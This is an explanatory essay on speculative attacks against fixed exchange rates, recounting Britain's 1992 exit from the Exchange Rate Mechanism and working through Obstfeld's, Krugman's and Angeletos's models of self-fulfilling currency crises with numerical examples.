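# Speculative attacks and self-fulfilling crises against commitments that can be abandoned

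## Fixed exchange rates and how speculators attack them

A fixed exchange rate, or peg, is a government's promise to keep its currency at or near a stated price in another currency. The government can break this promise by devaluing, which means moving to a new, lower fixed price, or by floating the currency, which means letting the market set the price. When enough traders expect either, they sell the currency heavily, planning to buy it back more cheaply afterwards. Economists call this a speculative attack. The selling adds to the pressure on the government, so traders can help cause the devaluation they are betting on.

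Speculators were attacking currencies long before the 1990s. An article in Slate (1997) cites attacks on the French franc in the 1920s and the runs that ended the Bretton Woods exchange-rate system in the early 1970s. Attacks became frequent in the 1990s. Svensson (1993), in *Fixed Exchange Rates as a Means to Price Stability*, counted eleven European currencies, including the pound, that had come under attack by the late spring of 1993, and only three of them had avoided being devalued or floated.

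A government with a record of inflation often pegs its currency to that of a low-inflation country, hoping to borrow the reputation of that country's central bank. Firms and unions that believe in the peg should then hold down prices and wages, because they expect no devaluation to make overpriced exports competitive again.

The promise lasts as long as the government finds it worth keeping. The government's exit option is its known ability to abandon the promise, and its exit cost is the reputational, political or legal loss it would suffer by doing so.

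### Two means of defence

A central bank can hold up its currency by buying it, and it pays for the purchases out of its reserves, the stock of foreign currency that it can sell for this purpose. It can also raise short-term interest rates, so that holding the currency earns more and borrowing it in order to sell it costs more. (Ireland, Portugal and Spain also tried temporary controls on moving money abroad in the crises of 1992 and 1993, but these two are the standard tools.)

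Central banks' reserves look small compared with the currency market. Svensson put turnover on the world's foreign exchange markets at about $1,000 billion a day in the spring of 1992, against about $400 billion of reserves in all the central banks of the G-10, a group of large industrial economies. France had about $29 billion in August 1992, and by one estimate its central bank spent more than $27 billion on a single day in July 1993. A central bank can borrow more reserves, but it must repay in foreign currency, so the debt grows in terms of its own currency if the peg breaks. Svensson notes that such losses can wipe out a central bank's capital and force it to ask parliament for more.

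*The Mirage of Fixed Exchange Rates* (1995) takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that industrial countries easily have the resources to beat almost any private attack but may lack the credibility to do it without great harm to the rest of the economy. The two views are closer than they look. A central bank that buys pounds takes them out of circulation. If it does nothing further, pounds become scarce, overnight interest rates rise, and traders struggle to borrow more pounds to sell. Usually, though, the central bank puts the pounds back into the money market to keep domestic interest rates unchanged. Economists call this sterilised intervention, and Svensson reports that studies find it has little effect on exchange rates. A government's ability to defend its currency therefore depends less on the size of its reserves than on how high it will let interest rates go, and for how long.

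### A one-way bet

Suppose the pound stands at 2.778 German marks, the lowest price its peg allows. A trader borrows £100 million and sells it for 277.8 million marks. This is short selling, which means selling something borrowed in the hope of buying it back for less before returning it. Five days later the government abandons the peg, and the pound falls by 10%, to about 2.50 marks. The trader now needs only 250 million marks to buy back the £100 million and repay the loan. The 27.8 million marks left over are worth about £11.1 million at the new rate.

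If the peg holds, the trader buys the pounds back at about the price they sold for and loses the interest. Five days' interest on £100 million at 10% a year is about £137,000, less whatever the marks earned. The possible gain is about eighty times that loss, so a trader who puts the chance of a devaluation above about 1.2% expects to profit.

In *Currency Crises*, Krugman, Rogoff and colleagues (1999) call this a "one-way option", though "one-way bet" is more common. Both terms exaggerate a little, because a pound at its floor can still rise. If it rises by half a percent before the trader buys it back, that costs about another £500,000 and raises the break-even chance to about one in eighteen, which still leaves the trader with good odds. Much of the trader's gain comes from the central bank, which bought pounds at 2.778 marks that are now worth 2.50.

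Despite these odds, traders don't flee every peg at the first rumour. Krugman and colleagues conjecture that small frictions, such as dealing costs and the trouble of arranging credit, deter bets on an unlikely devaluation, because over a few days even a tiny fee outweighs a small expected gain. If that is right, more efficient markets may have made currency crises more frequent.

A trader can also attack a currency without a large loan, by agreeing today to deliver pounds at a set price next month (a forward sale). Many other sellers are investors withdrawing their money. Svensson explains that before September 1992, investors had borrowed marks at low interest and put the money into Italian lira and Swedish kronor at high interest, expecting the gap between the rates to close. Once they doubted the pegs, they had good reason to take that money out quickly.

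To put the trader off, interest has to eat up the gain. Svensson gives the sum for someone certain of a 10% devaluation within a week. It takes 10% a week, or 520% a year, over and above the foreign interest rate. If the trader expects the devaluation tomorrow, the same sum gives 3,650%. Faint suspicions are expensive to answer too. A one-in-twenty chance of a 10% fall overnight amounts to an expected fall of 0.5%, and Drazen (2003), in *Interest Rate Defense against Speculative Attack as a Signal*, calculates that offsetting an expected fall of that size takes an annual rate of over 500%. (Drazen compounds the nightly rate over a year. Without compounding it is about 180%, and in either case the trader pays half a percent for the night.)

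Sweden's central bank raised its overnight lending rate to 500% in September 1992 and kept the krona pegged. When traders attacked again in November, the bank lost reserves worth about $25 billion in six days and let the krona float. Hong Kong raised overnight rates to several hundred percent in October 1997, and its peg survived.

Drazen asks why raising interest rates ever works as a defence, since even a very high rate costs little to a speculator who expects a devaluation within days. Drazen's answer is that traders treat the rate as information about the government. Only a government that would lose a lot by abandoning the peg will put its own economy through such rates, so doing so shows that it intends to keep the peg. But high rates can also look like a sign of panic or of nearly exhausted reserves, which encourages traders to sell. The evidence is unclear, and one study that Drazen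 cites, covering more than 300 attacks, concluded that high interest rates were neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent a devaluation.

### How doubt raises the cost of a peg

Interest rates rise under suspicion even when the central bank has no wish to punish anybody. People who keep their money in pounds while expecting the pound to fall want compensation for the risk. Economists write the condition as

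R = R* + (Eᵉ − E) / E

where R is the interest rate at home, R* the rate abroad, E today's price of foreign currency and Eᵉ the price people expect. They call it uncovered interest parity. While everyone trusts the peg, Eᵉ equals E and the two interest rates match. Christiano (2006), in *Lecture #16*, works an example of what happens when trust goes. If people see an even chance of a 10% fall within the month, the home interest rate has to rise by 5 percentage points a month, or 60 a year. If the central bank holds the rate lower than that, people sell, and it has to buy what they sell out of its reserves.

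Everyone who borrows pays these rates, not just speculators. Firms put off investment. Banks suffer because they fund long-term loans with short-term deposits. Christiano imagines a bank with $100 of long-term loans that earn 5% and $90 of short-term deposits. If the deposit rate jumps to 10%, the bank takes in $5 a year and owes $9. The damage also depends on how a country's debts are structured. Svensson observes that higher rates reached households faster in Britain, where most mortgages had floating rates, than in Sweden, where most were fixed. Italy's government had to sell large amounts of treasury bills at auction, which volatile interest rates could disrupt. Voters will tolerate less of this damage where unemployment is already high.

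The cost of keeping a peg depends partly on whether people believe in it. In *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?*, Krugman (1996) says a government deciding whether to stay weighs this cost, the gain from a cheaper currency, and the cost of leaving. A peg that is worth keeping while people trust it may not be worth keeping once they stop. Past doubts can also do harm. Krugman and colleagues mention unions that once expected a devaluation and won wages that leave the country's industry uncompetitive without one.

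A peg can survive this pressure. According to Christiano, people came to expect a devaluation before the French presidential election of 1995, and France had to hold its interest rates 3 percentage points above Germany's, but it kept its peg.

### The rules of the Exchange Rate Mechanism

The Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM) was a European system that began in 1979 and held member currencies within bands around agreed rates. Its founding text is a resolution of the European Council (1978), the meeting of the European Community's heads of government. Each currency had a central rate against the ECU, a basket of the members' currencies, and these rates determined a central rate between every pair of currencies. A currency could move 2.25% either side of its central rate against each of the others, though some members could choose a wider band of up to 6%.

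Sterling joined the exchange rate mechanism in October 1990 with the wider band. The Bank of England's *The exchange rate mechanism of the European monetary system* (1990) gives a central rate of 2.95 marks to the pound, with a floor of 2.7780 and a ceiling of 3.1320. In practice the limits were often tighter, because a currency had to stay inside its band against every other member at once. On 22 October 1990 the pound could fall no lower than 2.8726 marks without breaking its limit against the Spanish peseta, then the strongest currency in the system.

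When two currencies reached the edge of their permitted band, both central banks had to intervene. If the pound fell to its floor against the mark, the Bank of England and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, both had to use marks to buy any pounds offered at that rate, without limit. A central bank that ran short of the other currency could automatically borrow as much as it needed, but had to repay in about three months. In theory this was a formidable defence, because the Bundesbank could create unlimited marks.

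The Bundesbank disliked the duty to support other currencies without limit, because the marks it created to buy them could feed inflation in Germany, which it was required by law to prevent. Its president, Otmar Emminger, raised the danger before the system began, in a letter to Chancellor Helmut Schmidt kept among the Bundesbank's *EMS* papers (1978). He wrote that if the duty to intervene ever threatened German monetary stability, the bank assumed the government would rescue it by changing exchange rates or by granting an "at least temporary release" from the duty. The "unlimited" support therefore had a limit, and Germany would judge when it had been reached. Svensson describes the support the Bundesbank gave other currencies in practice as selective and limited. *Britain's Last Currency Crisis* (Naef 2022) recounts how the Bundesbank invoked the letter in September 1992 to stop supporting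 the lira.

Members could also leave a central rate lawfully by changing it. The European Council's resolution required every participating country to agree, in a procedure that included the European Commission. According to Naef, officials usually met on a Saturday, finance ministers ratified the result on the Sunday, and they announced a new grid early on Monday. Chancellor Schmidt thought the embarrassment useful. In the Bundesbank's *EMS* transcript (1978) of a meeting with its council, he says that having to announce a devaluation by formal decision hangs over every government "like a sword of Damocles". The rules thus made it harder to abandon a rate but still allowed it. For some years that seemed to be enough. There was no general change of rates after 1987, and Svensson's estimates suggest that by the spring of 1992 investors expected none among the system's original members.

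### What economists disagree about

Some of this is common ground. As the Slate article puts it, a currency with enough credibility never comes under attack, and one with too little always does. Where a currency falls between those extremes depends on its fundamentals, the economic and political conditions that make its peg easier or harder to keep. These include reserves, debt, unemployment and the government's commitment to the peg. Krugman and colleagues describe a middle range of fundamentals in which a crisis can happen but need not, and consider the width of that range a hard empirical question.

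*Policy Making and Speculative Attacks in Models of Exchange Rate Crises* (Corsetti and Cavallari, 1996) compares two accounts of how a peg collapses. In the first, the government's policies cannot support the peg forever, and traders who foresee its end sell before it arrives. In the second, the government chooses whether to give up the peg, and doubts about it can raise wages and interest rates until keeping it is worse for the government than abandoning it. The economist Maurice Obstfeld, whom Krugman quotes, drew the stronger conclusion from models of the second kind that "even sustainable pegs may be attacked and even broken". A collapse that happens only because people expected it is called a self-fulfilling crisis.

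Watching a crisis unfold does little to settle whether an attack destroys a commitment that would have lasted or only sets the date on which a failing one ends. On either account, the government would have held on for longer if nobody had attacked, and the dispute is over how much longer.

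## Britain's entry into and exit from the Exchange Rate Mechanism

Britain joined the ERM on 8 October 1990 and left it on 16 September 1992, a day the British call Black Wednesday. The Bank of England's currency dealers wrote daily reports, and William Allen, who ran the Bank's intervention, wrote an account from memory four days after the exit. Naef draws on both, so readers can follow the collapse almost by the hour.

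### Why Britain joined

Margaret Thatcher's government joined the ERM to bring down inflation. According to Naef, Thatcher thought of it as a "spine" for doing so. The government had already tried an unofficial version in 1987 and 1988, when Britain held the pound near 3 marks without belonging to the system (Eichengreen and Naef 2020, *Imported or Home Grown?*).

Most other members had a further reason to maintain their exchange rates. The Maastricht Treaty of February 1992 planned a single European currency by 1999, open only to countries that had kept their currencies stable within the ERM, so a country that devalued could be excluded. Britain had negotiated an opt-out from the single currency, so it had less to lose by leaving the ERM.

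The Treasury later doubted the decision to join at 2.95 marks to the pound. Its papers, quoted in The Independent's *Britain's exit from ERM on Black Wednesday cost £4bn*, describe the forecasts behind that decision as "spectacularly wrong". With better forecasts, officials might have delayed entry or arranged "a significantly lower rate".

At first membership seemed to work. According to the Bank of England's *Operation of monetary policy* (1992), it helped bring base rates, the benchmark for British bank lending, down from 15% to 10% in about eighteen months. The first cut came with entry itself (James, *Making a Modern Central Bank*, 2020). But rates could not go much lower, because investors could hold marks instead of pounds, and German rates were rising.

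### German interest rates and British mortgages

Germany reunified five days before Britain joined. Its government was paying for new infrastructure and income support in the east, largely with borrowed money. GlobalCapital's *Old Money* puts German inflation at close to 5%. The Bundesbank responded by raising its discount rate, one of the rates at which it lent to banks, from 6% at the end of 1989 to 8% at the end of 1991 and 8.75% in July 1992.

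Other members had to match these rises or spend reserves to support their currencies. Britain was in recession and wanted lower rates, so a policy that suited Germany was making Britain's slump worse.

Eichengreen and Naef argue that the dollar's fall added to the strain. The United States went into recession in 1990 and cut its interest rates, and the dollar fell by nearly 20% against the mark between July 1991 and September 1992. Much of the money that investors moved out of dollars went into marks rather than pounds or lira, which pushed the mark up against the other ERM currencies.

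In earlier years the members would probably have changed their exchange rates, as they had about once every eight months in the system's first four years. Most of them then had controls on moving money abroad, so officials could discuss a devaluation without setting off a rush to sell the currency. By 1992 they had removed nearly all of these controls to create a single European market, and even talk of a devaluation could start the selling.

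That left higher interest rates as the main defence. Because British mortgages had floating rates, this hurt homeowners with mortgages, a group the government particularly wanted to protect. The Conservatives had made wider home ownership one of their main promises, and many of their voters had mortgages. Naef thinks speculators realised that the government wanted the peg but not the interest rates that might be needed to keep it.

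### The Bundesbank's private exit

Britain had also tied the pound to the Deutschmark, and the Bundesbank had its own way out of supporting other currencies. In November 1978 its president, Otmar Emminger, had written to ask for the option of being released from this duty, and two weeks later Chancellor Schmidt came to Frankfurt to reply. The Bundesbank transcript of the meeting shows that he agreed with the request but refused to put his agreement in writing. If it leaked, he said, French and Italian newspapers would attack their own governments for accepting such a "dodgy promise" from the Germans. He quoted a Latin maxim that nobody is obliged to do more than they can, and added that each country decides for itself where that limit lies.

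The documents suggest that the arrangement was less formal than the exchange of letters between Emminger and the finance minister that Eichengreen and Naef describe. The Bundesbank papers include a telex from the minister that arrived on the day Emminger wrote his letter, and Emminger enclosed it. The telex covers the legal basis of the new system and the bank's independence. The bank's only assurances on the duty to intervene were spoken ones from Schmidt and the minister, and a "yes" that Schmidt said he had noted on his copy of Emminger's letter.

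Emminger meant the Bundesbank to stop intervening for only a few days or weeks, after which the system would resume at new exchange rates. Helmut Schlesinger, then a member of the bank's council, told Schmidt at the same meeting that changing exchange rates was the normal remedy and that a release from the duty to intervene was a last resort. By 1992 Schlesinger was the Bundesbank's president, and he still preferred to change the rates.

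### The summer of 1992

On 2 June 1992 Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, a result that polls had not predicted. The single currency now might never arrive, so governments had less reason to put up with painful interest rates to qualify for it. The lira fell to the bottom of its band, and the Bank of Italy had to buy it.

Pressure on the pound hardly changed after the Danish vote. Eichengreen and Naef built a daily index of the pressure on each currency from how far it fell, how far its central bank's interest rate stood above Germany's, and how much central banks spent supporting it, with each measure scaled by its usual variation. Sterling scored about 1.1 both before and after the vote, while the lira's score more than doubled overnight. The index also shows heavy pressure on the Finnish and Swedish currencies in April, so the trouble began before the Danish vote.

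France had called a referendum on the Maastricht Treaty for Sunday 20 September 1992, and polls showed a very close race. The Treasury and the Bank of England were preparing to defend the pound when markets opened the next morning, but the attack came five days earlier, on Wednesday 16 September.

### From Bath to the lira's devaluation

European finance ministers and central bankers met in Bath on 4 and 5 September. Norman Lamont, the British chancellor, repeatedly pressed Schlesinger to cut German interest rates. Schlesinger conceded only that he saw no immediate need to raise them. Lamont then told reporters that Germany had firmly promised not to raise them. The Bank's dealers believed this, and in their report the following Monday they referred to the Bundesbank's "commitment on interest rates".

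On Tuesday 8 September the central bank governors met in Basel, and the head of the Bank of France suggested that they reaffirm the outcome of the Bath meeting. Schlesinger objected that the Bundesbank was not a party to any such agreement, "nor could it be". While in Basel he also spoke to George Soros, a hedge fund manager, who left convinced that the lira and the pound would soon fall. Finland gave up its peg the same day.

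The dealers were still fairly calm about sterling, which they described that day as "uncomfortable but not under great pressure". The pressure index was consistent with their view, at 0.9 for the pound and 13.2 for the lira on Friday 11 September.

On the Saturday the Bundesbank, with the German finance ministry's agreement, used its 1978 understanding to stop supporting the lira, which forced Italy to devalue. On Sunday European officials announced a devaluation of about 7%, made by lowering the lira's central rate by 3.5% and raising the other currencies' rates by 3.5%. They skipped the usual committee meeting, partly for fear that the discussion would turn to the French franc a week before the referendum. Britain refused to devalue alongside Italy.

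The Bundesbank cut its discount rate by half a percentage point in return. Traders thought the cut was too small, but the Financial Times ran the headline "Bundesbank Bows to External Pressure". Naef believes the coverage humiliated the bank's leaders, who prized their independence, and made them want to correct the impression that they had given in.

By Monday 14 September the dealers were worried, and wrote that the market saw sterling as "the next devaluation candidate". On Tuesday the pound fell by 1.16%, and the Bank spent $788 million supporting it. Downing Street told the press that the probability of a change in ERM rates was "zero". Sterling's pressure index rose to 2.5, still below its level on 25 August.

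After the London market closed on Tuesday, Schlesinger spoke to reporters from Handelsblatt, a German business newspaper, and the Wall Street Journal. He said that a broader change of exchange rates would have worked better and he could not rule out further pressure on currencies. Handelsblatt sent a summary to the news agencies before the Bundesbank's press office had approved it, and by 8 pm traders could read it. When the Bank of England rang to complain, the Bundesbank replied that the story was "unauthorised" but did not say it was wrong.

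Traders had just seen the lira devalued, and the head of the Bundesbank, the system's most important central bank, seemed to think other currencies should have been devalued too. The interview's importance is part of a wider dispute about whether sterling could have stayed in the ERM. Allen (2022), in *Book Review*, takes a middle position, writing that the Bundesbank "shoved" the pound out but that the pound might not have lasted there anyway.

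### 16 September 1992

The pound fell below its floor overnight. The Bank of England usually intervened in secret, but that morning it wanted traders to see it buying pounds. Allen's note records public purchases of £325 million between 8 and 8.30 am and another £300 million soon afterwards. By 9 am the Bank had spent over £1 billion, about 8% of what it would spend that day, and the dealers reported only "momentary success".

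The Bank normally announced interest rate changes at 9.45 am, but the government did not raise the rate from 10% to 12% until 11 am. Naef takes the delay as a sign that the government was arguing over how a rise would affect mortgage holders, and thinks traders took it as proof that ministers were hesitating. The dealers noted that the rise "failed to stem" the selling.

At 2.15 pm the government announced a second rise, to 15%, which would take effect the next day. This one slowed the selling, but the pound stayed at its floor. Even at 15% a year, a week's interest is about 0.3% of the sum borrowed, far too little to deter anyone who expected a devaluation. The rises could help only by showing resolve, and the government did not show much, because it had needed an extra hour and a quarter to agree on the earlier two-point rise.

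By then, according to Allen's note, the Bank had advised the government to leave the ERM, but ministers did not do so until the end of the day. John Major, the prime minister, kept his scheduled appointments to give an impression of normality. Britain asked the other members to suspend the whole system temporarily, so that it would not have to leave alone or devalue. The French government refused because it needed the ERM to survive until its referendum four days later. The Bundesbank insisted that everyone follow the rules, which obliged the Bank to keep buying pounds at the floor for as long as Britain remained a member, so the Bank used up more reserves while the discussions continued.

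The Bank also tried to make traders think that other central banks still had faith in the pound. At its request, the Bundesbank bought £100 million and the Bank of France £50 million, without telling the press that they were spending Britain's money. Robin Leigh-Pemberton, the Bank's governor, later complained in a letter to Schlesinger that the Bundesbank had bought sterling only on Britain's account and had made clear that it would not buy any on its own.

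At 4 pm the Bank told other central banks that Britain was leaving the ERM temporarily. Lamont told the public at 7.30 pm, and the government cancelled the second rate rise before it took effect. Italy let the lira float the same evening and Spain devalued the peseta by 5%. France came under attack next but kept its peg. Sterling's pressure index for the day was 49.7, the highest Eichengreen and Naef found for any currency between 1986 and 1995.

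### What Britain spent and what it lost

Estimates of the cost of defending the pound differ widely, mostly because they measure different things. Some come from the central banks' daily reports to one another, which Eichengreen and Naef collected from the Bank of England's archive. The Herald, The Independent and Central Banking's *Cost of UK's fight to stay in ERM* reported others, which come from official papers that the government released years later.

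| Amount | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $22.6 billion | Foreign currency sold in the 24 hours to 4 pm on 16 September | Eichengreen and Naef |
| Almost $40 billion | Foreign currency sold in August and September 1992 | The Herald |
| $20.3 billion | Sales minus purchases, June 1992 to August 1993 | Eichengreen and Naef |
| £3.3 billion ($4.9 billion) | The Treasury's estimate of the cost of intervening | Central Banking |
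| £800 million | Loss on defending the pound, April to September 1992 | The Independent |

The three larger amounts are sales of foreign currency, for which the Bank received pounds. The total for fourteen months is smaller than the total for one day, probably because it is net of the foreign currency that the Bank bought back after the exit to rebuild its reserves.

The Treasury's total of $40 billion is harder to reconcile with the other evidence. It implies about $17 billion of sales outside the worst 24 hours, yet the pressure index was far lower on every other day than on 16 September. Either the Bank sold substantial amounts on many quieter days, or the Treasury's total includes transactions that are missing from the daily reports. If the Bank was selling steadily, the pound was under more strain that summer than the dealers' calm tone suggests.

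Traders at the time could not see how far Britain's reserves had fallen. The Herald reports that the reserves, after subtracting what Britain owed, went from plus $18 billion to minus $16 billion, while the published figures showed a fall of only $2 billion. The government had made up the difference by borrowing and through swaps worth around $12.5 billion. In these swaps, the Bank received foreign currency immediately and promised to return it later. The published reserves included the currency but not the obligation to return it. In a letter that November, Lamont's private secretary called this a "secret negative forward book", and by then Lamont was uneasy about the concealment.

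Britain's loss depends on how far the pound fell before the Bank of England bought back the foreign currency it had spent. That week The Independent put the loss at up to £1 billion, based on a fall of 5% to 10%. In March 1994 a minister told Parliament that "no unambiguous estimate" was possible (Hansard, 1994).

The Treasury did estimate the loss in private. Its minute *The cost of Black Wednesday reconsidered* (2005) puts it at £3.3 billion, measured at February 1994. To get this figure, the Treasury compared the reserves Britain had at later dates with those it would have had if the Bank had not intervened on Black Wednesday or in the run-up to it. Another Treasury minute, *The cost of intervention* (2005), gives a figure of $4.19 billion for August 1992 to April 1993.

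The comparison assumes that the pound would have fallen anyway. Any marks and dollars the Bank had kept would then have become worth more in pounds, so part of the £3.3 billion is a gain that Britain missed. The rest is a trading loss on foreign currency that the Bank borrowed, sold and then had to buy back at a higher price. The £800 million seems to be a trading loss of this kind. The Independent's headline figure of £4 billion apparently adds it to the £3.3 billion, which probably counts it twice.

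Soros became the most famous winner. Press accounts, including one in The Independent, put his gain at £1 billion, though the University of Portsmouth's *Why Black Wednesday still matters* qualifies the figure with "reportedly". If the pound fell by 10%, making £1 billion would have required short sales of about £9 billion, nearly three-quarters of the pounds the Bank bought that day. His actual gain may have been smaller, or the £1 billion may include profits from other trades or from the pound's later fall.

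### Britain after the exit

The selling stopped as soon as the Bank no longer had a floor to defend, and the pressure index for sterling was back to 0.2 the next day. Britain could also set interest rates to suit its own economy. Later in September the Bank signalled a cut of one percentage point, and the Bank of England's *Operation of monetary policy* (1993) shows base rates at about 7% by the end of the year, less than half the rate the government had announced on the afternoon of 16 September.

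Once the pound was no longer tied to the mark, the government needed another way to persuade people that it would control inflation. It adopted an inflation target in October 1992, and in 1997 a new government gave the Bank control of interest rates. Allen, who worked at the Bank throughout, believes the more formal and open procedures that came with the target greatly improved its decisions.

The economy recovered well. Prospect's *A tale of two exits* (2017) describes a surge in exports and the start of a long boom, which it attributes mainly to lower interest rates, but also to the cheaper pound. Opinion soon changed, and some people began to speak of "White Wednesday". Even a letter written inside the Treasury after the exit described devaluation as "a blessing in disguise".

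Leaving the ERM was only one reason the British economy did well afterwards. Prospect also mentions the new single European market, which made it easier for British firms to export. Inflation had already come down while Britain was a member, and Major has argued that this made the later stability possible. German interest rates fell in 1993, so Britain would probably have got some relief even if it had stayed. Still, it is hard to find evidence that the exit did the economy much harm.

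Leaving the mechanism badly damaged the government. The Conservatives lost their reputation for managing the economy, and their poll ratings collapsed. Major wrote a letter of resignation, but colleagues persuaded him not to send it. OMFIF's *Six lessons from Black Wednesday for today’s central bankers* (2022) links the party's anger in 1992 to Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union. The ministers deciding whether to give up the peg therefore had much more to lose from leaving than the country did, which may be one reason they spent so much before they left.

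## The case that expectations alone can break a sustainable commitment

On 16 September 1992, Britain could in principle have kept defending the pound by borrowing more marks and raising interest rates beyond 15%, but ministers decided that leaving the Exchange Rate Mechanism was better. In older theories of currency crises, the government makes no such decision. It prints money to cover its deficits and holds its peg until its reserves run out.

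Maurice Obstfeld built his analysis around the government's decision to keep or abandon a currency peg, to show how suspicion alone could bring down a peg that would otherwise have lasted. Economists call models built around this decision second-generation models. Krugman traces most of them to Obstfeld's *The Logic of Currency Crises* (1994), though he thinks people have concluded too much from them.

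### Two traders and a central bank

In *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features*, Obstfeld (1995) reduces the problem to a game between two traders. Each has 6 units of the home currency and must choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold it or sell it to the central bank for foreign currency at one for one. Selling costs 1. If the traders take all the reserves, the government devalues and foreign currency becomes 50% more expensive, so each unit of reserves a trader bought brings a profit of 0.5.

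The payoffs depend on how much the central bank has to sell:

| Reserves | Neither sells | Only one sells | Both sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 each | Seller −1, holder 0 | −1 each |
| 10 | 0 each | Seller −1, holder 0 | 1.5 each |
| 6 | 0 each | Seller 2, holder 0 | 0.5 each |

With reserves of 20, the traders can't break the peg even together, because they have only 12 units between them. Anyone who sells loses the cost of selling, so both hold.

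With reserves of 6, either trader can break the peg alone, for a profit of 3 less the cost of 1. If both sell, each gets 3 units of reserves and still makes a net profit of 0.5. Selling is better whatever the other trader does, so the peg falls.

With reserves of 10, if only one trader sells, the central bank keeps 4 units and the peg survives. If both sell, they take 5 units each, and each makes 1.5 after subtracting the cost of 1 from a gain of 2.5. Each trader should therefore do what they expect the other to do. The game has two Nash equilibria, meaning pairs of choices in which neither trader could do better by changing only their own. The peg lasts in one and collapses in the other, even though the reserves and the traders are the same.

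Both traders would prefer the collapse, since each would gain 1.5 instead of nothing, but selling is profitable on average only if the chance that the other also sells is above 40%. Chamley (2012) compares the speculators' position to a stag hunt, a standard game in which hunters can bring down a stag only if they all take part. Real currency markets have thousands of traders rather than two.

The reserves in this game are best read as how much money the government is willing to spend, or how much economic pain it is willing to accept, before it gives up. But the game assumes the 50% devaluation without explaining why a currency that was sound before the attack should be worth less afterwards.

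### Why a sound currency would fall

Obstfeld (1984) had answered this about ten years earlier in *Rational and Self-Fulfilling Balance-of-Payments Crises*, a working paper that reached its final form in 1986. It describes a country whose policies could support its peg forever. The country's money supply equals its reserves plus domestic credit, which is roughly what the central bank has lent at home. Domestic credit fluctuates around a constant level, and never by enough to exhaust the reserves.

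Suppose the country has 100 units of money, matched by 20 of reserves and 80 of domestic credit, and a unit of foreign currency costs 1 unit of home money. Traders buy all the reserves, which takes 20 units of home money out of circulation. Home money is now scarcer, so if the government's policies stay the same, the price of foreign currency falls to 0.80. Everyone who joined the run paid 1 for currency that is now worth 0.80. Because traders foresee this loss, none of them joins, even if they expect everyone else to.

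The outcome changes if people expect the government to respond to a run by printing money. It might have to, because it has lost its reserves and may find that foreigners no longer lend to it. Obstfeld mentions Argentina and Chile, where financial disorder and flight of money abroad seemed to foreshadow higher inflation. People who expect inflation want to hold less money. In the model the amount they want to hold is

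M = αS − β × (expected rise in S)

where S is the price of foreign currency, and α and β are positive constants. Take α as 100 and β as 600, and suppose that people expect S to rise by 0.05 each period once the printing starts. The 80 units of money left after the run then have to equal 100S − 30, which makes S equal to 1.10. The run now pays 10%, and everybody has a reason to join it.

The same peg, with the same reserves and policies, is safe if people expect the government to change nothing after a run, but vulnerable if they expect it to give in. The run is profitable because of how people expect the government to use its option to abandon the peg. This can happen even if the government had no plans to inflate and would never have done so without a run.

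### The crisis zone

The 1984 model still has a government that reacts mechanically once its reserves are gone. The later models give it a choice, and Krugman condenses them into a single expression for what the government loses:

H = (ad + bε)² + C

Here d is the overvaluation, or how far the peg stands above the exchange rate the government would choose if it had made no promise, and ε is the devaluation people expect. The constants a and b measure how much each hurts the government, and C is the exit cost, which it bears only if it leaves the peg. Leaving gives the government the exchange rate it wants and ends the expectation of a further fall, so its whole loss is then C.

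If people trust the peg, ε is zero, and the government leaves only if (ad)² exceeds C. If people expect it to leave, they expect the currency to fall by the full overvaluation, so ε equals d, and the government leaves if ((a + b)d)² exceeds C. The second condition is easier to meet, and the crisis zone is the range of fundamentals where only that condition holds. In this range, a commitment survives if people trust it but collapses if they attack it.

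Setting a and b to 1 and C to 100 gives these results:

| Overvaluation | Loss from staying, if trusted | Loss from staying, if attacked | Loss from leaving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 16 | 64 | 100 | Stays either way |
| 7% | 49 | 196 | 100 | Stays if trusted, leaves if attacked |
| 11% | 121 | 484 | 100 | Leaves either way |

The crisis zone runs from 5% to 10%. Below 5%, an attack fails even if every trader expects it to succeed, and above 10% the peg falls even without an attack. At 7%, the government keeps the peg if people expect it to and abandons the peg if they expect that instead.

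The width of the zone depends on b, the harm done by expected devaluation. If b were 3 instead of 1, the zone would begin at 2.5%. There would be no zone if b were zero. Britain's b was high because its mortgages had floating rates.

The expression also links traders' suspicion to real trouble. If the peg is not overvalued, traders have no reason to expect a devaluation, since a government that abandoned it would keep the same exchange rate. The expression adds the two kinds of harm before squaring them, so expected devaluation does more damage to a government that is already suffering.

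### How wages can force a devaluation

Interest rates are one way in which expectations hurt a government. Obstfeld's own model of 1995 works through wages and unemployment, and Angeletos (2013), in *Crises and Multiple Equilibria*, gives a short version of it. Workers and firms move first. They agree on wages after guessing how much the government will devalue, a guess written πᵉ. The government then sees the wages and chooses the actual devaluation, π, which is zero if it keeps the peg. Output is

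y = ȳ + α(π − πᵉ)

where ȳ is its normal level and α is now the strength of its response to a surprise. An unexpected devaluation makes the country's goods cheaper and creates jobs. If people expect a devaluation that never comes, wages are too high for the exchange rate, and firms lay off workers.

The government wants output of y*, which is above the normal level, but it also dislikes devaluation, with a weight β. Its loss is

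L = (y* − y)² + βπ² + C

where it again pays C only if it leaves. Comparing its loss from staying with its loss from the best available devaluation, Angeletos finds that it leaves when

[α² / (α² + β)] × (y* − ȳ + απᵉ)² > C

The left side rises with πᵉ, so the more people expect a devaluation, the more likely the government is to choose one.

Let α and β both be 1, let normal output be 4% below what the government wants, and let C be 20. If workers trust the peg and accept wages that reflect this, the government's loss from staying is 4², or 16. The best devaluation is 2%, which halves the output shortfall but brings a loss of 4 + 4 + 20, or 28, so the government stays. If workers instead expect a 4% devaluation and win wages to match, staying doubles the shortfall to 8% and brings a loss of 64. Devaluing by 4% brings a loss of 16 + 16 + 20, or 52, so the government leaves the peg and devalues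 by the amount workers expected.

This devaluation leaves output where it would have been under a trusted peg, because wages have already risen to cancel the gain. The government's loss is 52 instead of 16. The government still devalues because wages are already set by then and keeping the peg would be worse. It would have done better if it had been unable to leave the peg and everybody had known it.

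Unemployment matters in this model because it determines whether expectations alone can break the peg. With the same exit cost, a government whose output is 3% below its target keeps the peg even if people expect a devaluation. At 4%, it abandons the peg only if people expect a devaluation, and at 7%, it does so even if they expect the peg to hold. A recession can therefore expose a country to a self-fulfilling crisis without making a collapse inevitable.

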